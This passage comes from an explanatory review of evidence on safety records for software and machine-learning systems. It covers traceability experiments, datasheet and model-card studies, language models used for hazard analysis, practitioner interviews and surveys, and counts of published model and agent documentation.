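There is good reason, however, to expect her to be broadly right, because most tests compare the code with its requirements and so find coding errors but not mistakes in the requirements. Suppose a project starts with 100 dangerous coding errors and ten dangerous flaws in its requirements. If testing catches 99 of the coding errors and none of the flaws, one coding error and ten flaws remain. If each is equally likely to cause an accident, flawed requirements will cause about 91 per cent of the accidents, even though coding errors were originally ten times as common.

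The developers could not safely test their code less. If they caught only 90 of the coding errors, the remaining ten would cause as many accidents as bad requirements. Leveson's claim may hold partly because ordinary software engineering already removes most of the errors that would otherwise count against it.

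## Experiments on traceability, documentation and hazard analysis

An accident happens once, so investigators can only judge what a better record would have changed. Experimenters can give such a record to some people, withhold it from others doing the same task, and compare the results.

### Maintenance and inspection with trace links

Mäder and Egyed (2016), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, asked 71 people to repeat real maintenance tasks on two existing programs. Half of the tasks came with trace links and half did not. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, because Mäder and Egyed wanted to measure how well they solved the problem and not how well they programmed. With links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. If "24 per cent faster" means 24 per cent less time, the links roughly doubled the number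 of correct solutions per hour:

1.5 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.97

This is a large benefit, although it doesn't account for the time needed to create and update the links. An engineer changing the delivery robot's stopping distance would probably find the affected functions sooner with links and miss fewer of them, which could prevent an injury. But the experiment measured correct changes of any kind, so a team could get the same benefit from changes unrelated to safety, such as a new layout for delivery receipts. The result also applies more to the planner than to the detector, whose weights have no such links.

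*Traceability and sysml design slices to support safety inspections* (Briand, Falessi and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that used trace links to help inspectors check whether a design meets its safety requirements, which can mean reading very large diagrams. The researchers linked each safety requirement to the relevant parts of the design and used the links to extract a "slice", a fragment that omits irrelevant detail but keeps enough context to make sense. For the requirement that the robot keep its stopping distance, a slice might show the detector's output, the planner's stop rule and the brakes, but not the lock on the grocery compartment.

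The researchers planted faults in a design, then gave one group of participants the design alone and the other group the design with the relevant slices. The group with slices was more often correct about whether the design met its requirements, was less often unsure, and needed less effort. However, a slice starts from an existing requirement, so it can't reveal a missing one.

### Datasheets and model cards

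In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets help people notice ethical problems in training data. The 23 participants, eight of them students, worked on an invented project for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software that would find faces in its security video, recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. Everyone received this brief and 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 71 per cent showed men and 89 per cent showed white people. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet.

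Each person worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, asking about ethical or legal issues last.

| When the person first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| Only after the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, which suggests that it led them to do so. The person who never raised an issue was also the only one who had a datasheet and didn't read it. But the groups were small. If the datasheet had no effect, a random division of the 23 people would still put at least seven of the eleven who spoke up unprompted in the datasheet group about 15 per cent of the time.

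Boyd also wrote the datasheet and disclosed two of the problems there: the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and the people in them had not necessarily consented. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether readers notice a problem that an author already knows about. An engineer who read in a datasheet that the robot's pictures dated from May and June would have had a reason to think about November, but the datasheet's author would have had to include the months.

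All eight people who worked without a datasheet and mentioned no issue while working named one during the interview. They evidently knew about such problems, so asking them at the right moment might have helped as much as a datasheet. Boyd acknowledges that some may have noticed a problem earlier but thought it irrelevant to the task.

Participants who noticed a problem also didn't necessarily know how to fix it. Those who wanted a better mix of faces disagreed about whether it should match the shops' customers, the American population or something else. One planned to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs.

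Bhat and colleagues tested DocML, their tool for writing model cards, in a similar comparison with 16 people who had shared a model before. DocML displays the card's sections beside the code and links them to the code they describe. Eight people used it and eight worked without it, after all 16 had read about model cards. They received a poor model card with three statements that contradicted the code, without being told about these errors. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, they completed the card for one of two models, then built a new model and updated the card.

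Three people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, for instance by noting that the model used race and ethnicity, and nobody in the other group did. This result is weaker than it looks because a technical fault meant that one of the three got the tool only at the end of the second task. DocML also shows an empty section called "Ethical Considerations", and people tend to fill in empty sections.

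The planted errors are a better test of whether the tool made the card more accurate. Each group had eight people with three errors each, and of the 24 possible corrections, the DocML group made nine and the other group made ten. The links helped people find code, while several people without them repeatedly scrolled through the whole file. But a link only takes readers to the right code, and they still have to notice that the card contradicts it. The participants were also new to the tool, and groups of eight are too small to reveal a modest improvement.

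### Language models as hazard analysts

A full hazard analysis takes experts a long time, so researchers have been trying to use language models for part of the work. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on this from 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 38 relied mainly on prompting, and another 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them. Prompted models quickly suggested useful hazards, but missed rare ones and repeated generic ones. The reviewers also criticise the field for testing on small or public examples, which a model may have seen in training. They propose a system for medical devices and plan to compare its output with experts' analyses.

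Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose that developers of ordinary software use STPA with a language model's help. Their evidence is a worked example, an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholder groups and 145 losses those groups might suffer. OpenAI's GPT-4o then helped to identify 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and to merge them into 50 under human supervision.

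The 50 hazards are still at least five times as many as the *STPA Handbook* recommends at this stage, and many have little to do with injury. Hong and colleagues chose three to work through: weak personalisation, no central place to monitor the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They did not choose the hazard that the app might recommend trails "during hazardous conditions", which could kill a hiker. The example was only meant to illustrate the method, but a team using the method would have to recognise which of the 50 hazards mattered most. We also can't tell from the number of hazards whether the model found anything that a careful developer would have missed.

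Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that limits how much a model can skip. For every command in the system, ordinary code creates a blank entry for each of STPA's four types of unsafe command. The model must either fill in the entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Other checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and standards that the tool can't verify. The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 21 rules for what it writes and eight for the software around it, such as keeping a log of every call to the model.

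The 21 rules were tested with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, for example by tempting the model to invent a citation. The average score rose from 1.03 out of 2 without the rules to 1.85 with them. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The rules made the tool better behaved, but the scores don't measure how many of a system's real hazards it finds.

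The number of unsafe commands the tool lists doesn't show how many distinct dangers it has found. When different models analysed the same three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), they listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, depending on the model. A longer list may include dangers missing from a shorter one, or it may split the same danger into several entries. The tool also relies on the model to identify the circumstances in which each command is dangerous.

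*The Competence Shadow* addresses hazards that a human reviewer misses when the analysis leaves them out. It cites a finding by Charalampidou and colleagues that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA. Current models would probably do better, but the finding concerns entries that a reviewer can see and correct, not omitted hazards.

Its main argument is a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of a system's safety problems, and a model finds 65 per cent. If the model writes a first draft, the engineer must find what she can of the remaining 35 per cent. The paper assumes that the draft's framing leaves 80 per cent of the possible problems within her reach, that she spends only 30 per cent of her effort looking beyond the draft, that she keeps 70 per cent of the findings the model didn't make, and that her manager allows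 her 60 per cent of the usual time. Her ability to find what the draft missed falls to about a tenth of normal:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

Together, she and the model then find:

0.65 + (0.35 × 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 0.68

So the pair finds 68 per cent of the problems, whereas she would have found 85 per cent alone. If she does her own analysis first and then asks the model what she missed, the pair would find 90 per cent by the same kind of calculation.

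The paper states that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work, so the 68 per cent is not an experimental result. With the same starting figures, the draft helps if the engineer keeps more than about 67 per cent of her usual ability to find hazards it missed, and harms the analysis if she keeps less. Four reductions of 10 per cent each would put her almost exactly at that threshold. An experiment could measure how much ability engineers keep by planting hazards in a design and giving only some of them a draft. Until someone runs one, asking engineers to write their own list first is a precaution that takes little effort.

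### What the experiments counted

The trail app and the competence calculation are not measured comparisons, so this table leaves them out.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäder and Egyed | Time and correct solutions | 24% faster, 50% more correct | Whether the changes affected a hazard |
| Briand and colleagues | Correct judgements about safety requirements, and effort | More correct, with less effort | Whether the requirements covered every hazard |
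| Boyd | People who raised an ethical issue unprompted | 7 of 11 with a datasheet, 4 of 12 without | Whether they would have solved the problem |
| Bhat and colleagues | People who wrote about ethics, and errors corrected | 3 of 8 against none of 8, and 9 errors against 10 | Whether a reader would have used the model more safely |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Scores for the tool's answers | 1.03 without rules, 1.85 with them | Which hazards the tool missed |

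None of these outcomes measures avoided harm, mainly because injuries are too rare to count in an experiment of this size. Suppose that delivery robots injure one person a year for every 100 robots, and that better records would halve this rate. Researchers would need to observe about 68 injuries across both groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 robots in each group, that would take around four and a half years.

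The experiment by Briand and colleagues comes closest to showing that a record helps people find a hazard. Its participants looked for violations of safety requirements, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the faults. A slice would probably help an inspector notice if someone had designed the robot's planner to command a stop at two metres when the robot needs three. Boyd's experiment is closer to open-ended discovery, since nobody told the participants what to look for, but its result is weaker and the datasheet revealed some of the answers.

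The inspection result should apply best to teams that already have written safety requirements, detailed design diagrams and up-to-date links between them. Aircraft manufacturers often have these, but a small company building a delivery robot may have none. Even with all three, a slice of the robot's design could show how the planner uses the detector's output but not why the detector misses someone in a dark coat.

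Working conditions also differ from those in the laboratory. The participants were asked to inspect the design and had time set aside for it, whereas Uber's managers seldom looked at the video of operators they already had. Traceability links in a real project may also be out of date, and an old link could produce a slice that omits a recently changed part of the design. An inspector who trusted that slice might do worse than one who read the whole design.

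## Surveys, interviews and counts of published records

Outside an experiment, one person has to decide that a record is worth keeping and another has to find time to use it. Researchers use interviews and surveys to learn how teams divide this work, and they count published documents to see how much of it reaches outsiders.

### Who looks for harm

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). They asked about "social and ethical risks", meaning any harmful effect of a learned system on its users, society or the environment. All 30 worked on such risks. Eleven were researchers, nine advisers or analysts, eight managers and two engineers.

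Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review team or programme. Ethicists and social scientists from outside the product teams often found the risks. Managers described reading a product team's documentation and recommending changes. So one group often wrote the records and another considered who might get hurt. Engineers routinely tested a model's accuracy, but one said that tests for social harm were "bespoke for every project". A product manager said that sociologists start from harm while engineers often start from failure, which is close to Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability.

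Working outside the product team gave reviewers some independence but little power. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and one ethics analyst admitted that their own work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Where review was optional, teams adopted it unevenly. Some reviewers who found a problem could not make anyone fix it.

Responsibility was also unclear among the people building the systems. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. In *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2024) interviewed 11 developers and machine learning scientists from nine companies. Practitioners reported that nobody was clearly responsible for testing the whole system. Someone might notice the robot waiting on a kerb ramp during that testing.

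Interviews like these are good for finding out which obstacles exist, but not how common they are. Rismani and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and referrals from those contacts, mostly at large companies and in North America. They also interviewed only people whose job included managing these risks, so companies that employed nobody to do this could not appear in the study.

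### First impressions of FMEA and STPA

In the second half of each interview, Rismani and colleagues explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion. The interviewees, who were not safety engineers, liked the structure of both methods, and many praised STPA for starting with stakeholders and what they could lose. FMEA seemed more familiar because some interviewees already did similar exercises.

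Their doubts are more informative than their praise, since people tend to be polite about a method that an interviewer has just explained. One doubt was about likelihood. In the version of FMEA they saw, engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A research scientist said that for many social harms you can't tell whether the chance is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Suppose a failure scores 8 for severity and 5 for detection, and its likelihood could be anything from 1 to 9. Its priority then lies somewhere between:

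8 × 1 × 5 = 40 and 8 × 9 × 5 = 360

A team could put such a failure almost anywhere on its list. STPA avoids this problem because it doesn't use likelihoods, but it needs a diagram of what controls what. Another research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to "write down a model of the entire system". This missing documentation gets in the way of hazard analysis. The robot's maker could have a complete record of every training run but no diagram that connects the operator, the planner and the brakes.

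Interviewees also asked how either method would work for a model with no defined use, and one product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Rismani and colleagues conclude that the methods could help if companies also changed their incentives. They cite an earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and judged that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Neither study settles whether the methods find hazards in learned systems, because people's opinions of a method after a short introduction mainly show whether they would try it.

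These interviews took place before ChatGPT was released and before the EU's AI Act became law, so some of the complaints are now partly out of date. For example, the EU's code of practice commits makers of the most capable models to naming who is responsible for systemic risk.

### Which practices teams report

An earlier survey, *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020), covered people who build machine learning systems more generally. The researchers collected 29 recommended practices from research papers, company white papers and blogs. They then asked 313 practitioners how far their teams had adopted each one, from "not at all" to "completely", and ranked the practices by adoption.

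| Practice | Rank out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Express the aim of training as a clear, measurable number | 1 |
| Keep versions of data, models, settings and training scripts | 3 |
| Label data in a strictly controlled process | 11 |
| Log each prediction with the model's version and input | 19 |
| Enforce fairness and privacy | 21 |
| Give each input feature an owner and write down why the model uses it | 29 |

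Teams were better at keeping versions, which software can do automatically, than at writing down reasons, which takes a person. The Ariane and Boeing investigators found a similar weakness, in that people had obscured the most important assumptions or kept them apart.

None of the 29 practices is a search for hazards, so respondents were not asked whether they did one. Serban and colleagues had interviewed five practitioners beforehand to check for missing practices, and found no sign that they had left out anything important. This suggests that in 2020 many people did not think of hazard analysis as part of good machine learning engineering, although teams building medical devices or cars may have done it under another name.

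In the survey, Serban and colleagues also asked teams whether they could easily trace a model's results back to its settings and input data. They predicted a team's answer from its answers about six practices, with a rank correlation of up to 0.93 on held-back answers (1 would mean a perfect match in order). Logging predictions with the model's version was very important to this prediction, despite its low adoption. The robot's investigator used such a log to identify which detector had missed the man at dusk.

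The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person rated both the team's habits and its results in a questionnaire that took about seven minutes. Somebody who thinks highly of their team will probably rate both highly. Nobody checked respondents' files to see whether the versions were there, and Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived effects rather than actual ones.

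Even so, an average of only 17 per cent of respondents chose "completely" for practices designed specifically for machine learning. If respondents overstated their adoption, the true figure was lower. The researchers advertised the survey through their contacts, social media and meetups, and people who care about good practice were probably more likely to answer it.

### Trace links and defects

Researchers can study traceability without relying on opinions by counting defects. In *Preventing Defects*, Rempel and Mäder (2017) measured how completely the existing trace links for each component in open-source projects supported its developers' tasks, such as finding the code behind a requirement. Components with more complete links tended to have fewer defects.

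This measures software as people actually built it, but the researchers did not choose which components got links. Careful developers may both write more links and make fewer mistakes. A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose experienced developers leave four defects in each component and inexperienced ones leave eight, and that links have no effect at all. Each group writes 100 components. The experienced developers link 80 of theirs and the inexperienced ones link 20. The average number of defects is then:

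- with links: (80 × 4 + 20 × 8) / 100 = 4.8
- without links: (20 × 4 + 80 × 8) / 100 = 7.2

Linked components have a third fewer defects, but this could be true even if the links did nothing. Mäder and Egyed supplied the links themselves in their experiment, and people still produced more correct solutions, so the difference is less likely to be entirely due to other causes. Together, the two studies are good evidence that trace links help developers write correct software.

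They don't extend that case to hazards. When the robot blocks the kerb ramp, its planner is meeting its requirements, so an engineer could close the complaint as "working as designed" without recording a defect. A component can therefore have complete links and no recorded defects but still pose a serious hazard.

### Four counts of what developers publish

Researchers can count the records a company publishes, though they usually can't read its internal files. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as of October 2022. About 43 per cent of the models there had a card, and the models with cards received 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used a program to search the cards for keywords and identify which sections had been filled in. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated how completely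 a smaller, more recent sample of 100 cards from the same site covered each topic.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company disclosed the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Newer models have since overtaken the ones scored, which included Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

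Agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as filling in forms on websites, with limited human involvement. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, using what was public at the end of 2025 and emails from developers. The first index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about how their risks were managed.

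These counts let readers compare the information that helps people use or choose a model with the information about its limits, misuse and risks.

| Source | Information about use or performance | Information about limits, misuse or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, all cards | Training section: 74.3% | Limitations section: 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues, cards with a section on uses | What the model is for: 58.2% | What not to use it for: 8.1% |
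| *AI Transparency Atlas* | Evaluation metrics: over 90% | Uses outside the model's scope: about 60% |
| Wan and colleagues | Tests of capabilities: 12 of 13 companies | Tests of risks: 4 of 13 companies |
| Staufer and colleagues | Capability benchmarks: 9 of 30 agents | Results of internal safety tests: 5 of 30 agents |

Information about limits and risks is scarcer in every row, although the gap varies widely. The percentages from the two studies of model cards don't show that cards improved between 2022 and 2025, because the samples and counting methods differed too much.

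### Why some fields stay empty

The simplest explanation, though only a partial one, is that developers avoid advertising their models' faults. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability tests because good results attract customers, while risk tests could help someone who later sues them. Reluctance to admit faults doesn't fully explain why only 15.4 per cent of Hugging Face cards had an evaluation section, even fewer than had one on limitations, since good test results wouldn't embarrass developers. Many authors probably skipped whatever needed extra work. Software can fill in some sections, and automatic model-building tools appear to have produced about 85 per cent of those on environmental impact.

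Popular models had better cards. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39 per cent had a limitations section and 47 per cent had an evaluation section. Of those that discussed limitations, 89 per cent included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use a medical model for diagnosis. These warnings are useful, but they may protect the author more than they help the reader. An engineer who read "Not for use in vehicles" on the card for the robot's detector would not learn that the detector misses people at dusk. The keyword search could not distinguish vague warnings from tested limits.

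Large companies omit different information. On average, they satisfied only 15 per cent of Wan and colleagues' indicators on the properties of their training data, compared with 32 per cent of those on risks, whereas training was the best-documented topic on Hugging Face. People who share a model for free often want others to build on it, while a company may face competitors who would copy its methods and publishers who would sue over its data. All 13 companies stated which uses of their models they prohibited. Such a policy takes little work to publish, and regulators expect one. The interests of whoever releases the model seem to explain these patterns better than any general preference for engineering records over safety records.

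The imbalance is clearest for agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields (56 per cent), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other fields (8 per cent). The gaps were most common for agents that businesses configure for their own use, such as those that answer customers' emails. Companies selling these agents often leave safeguards to the customer, but the customer can't inspect the underlying model, and the seller can't foresee every way the customer will use the agent.

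Only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself. For the others, a buyer might find tests of the underlying model, but an agent's safety also depends on what it can access and whether someone can stop it. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them.

### What an empty field can't show

An empty field means that researchers found no public information. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" in such cases and "none" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent replied, and developers commented in substance on just four of the 30 agents. A company that discloses nothing publicly might have a thorough hazard log that it shows only to its regulator. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score in the 2025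 transparency index, share nothing about their models' risks. Outsiders can fairly complain about this, but they can't conclude that the companies haven't studied those risks.

How much a company discloses also depends on its effort. After seeing their first scores, the 13 companies clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69. They could not have achieved this by changing how they trained their models, which were already on sale.

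The drop from the previous year's average of 58 is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different group of companies. Some companies did stop disclosing particular facts, which is better evidence. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

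None of these counts measures what happens after somebody reads the record. Liang and colleagues tested one effect by writing detailed cards, in about 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. They compared weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, with no significant change in the comparison models. In the other batch of 26, the new cards made no clear difference, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. More downloads suggest that a good card makes a model more attractive or easier to use. But an accurate section on limitations should also persuade some people not to download the model, which would count as a failure by this measure.
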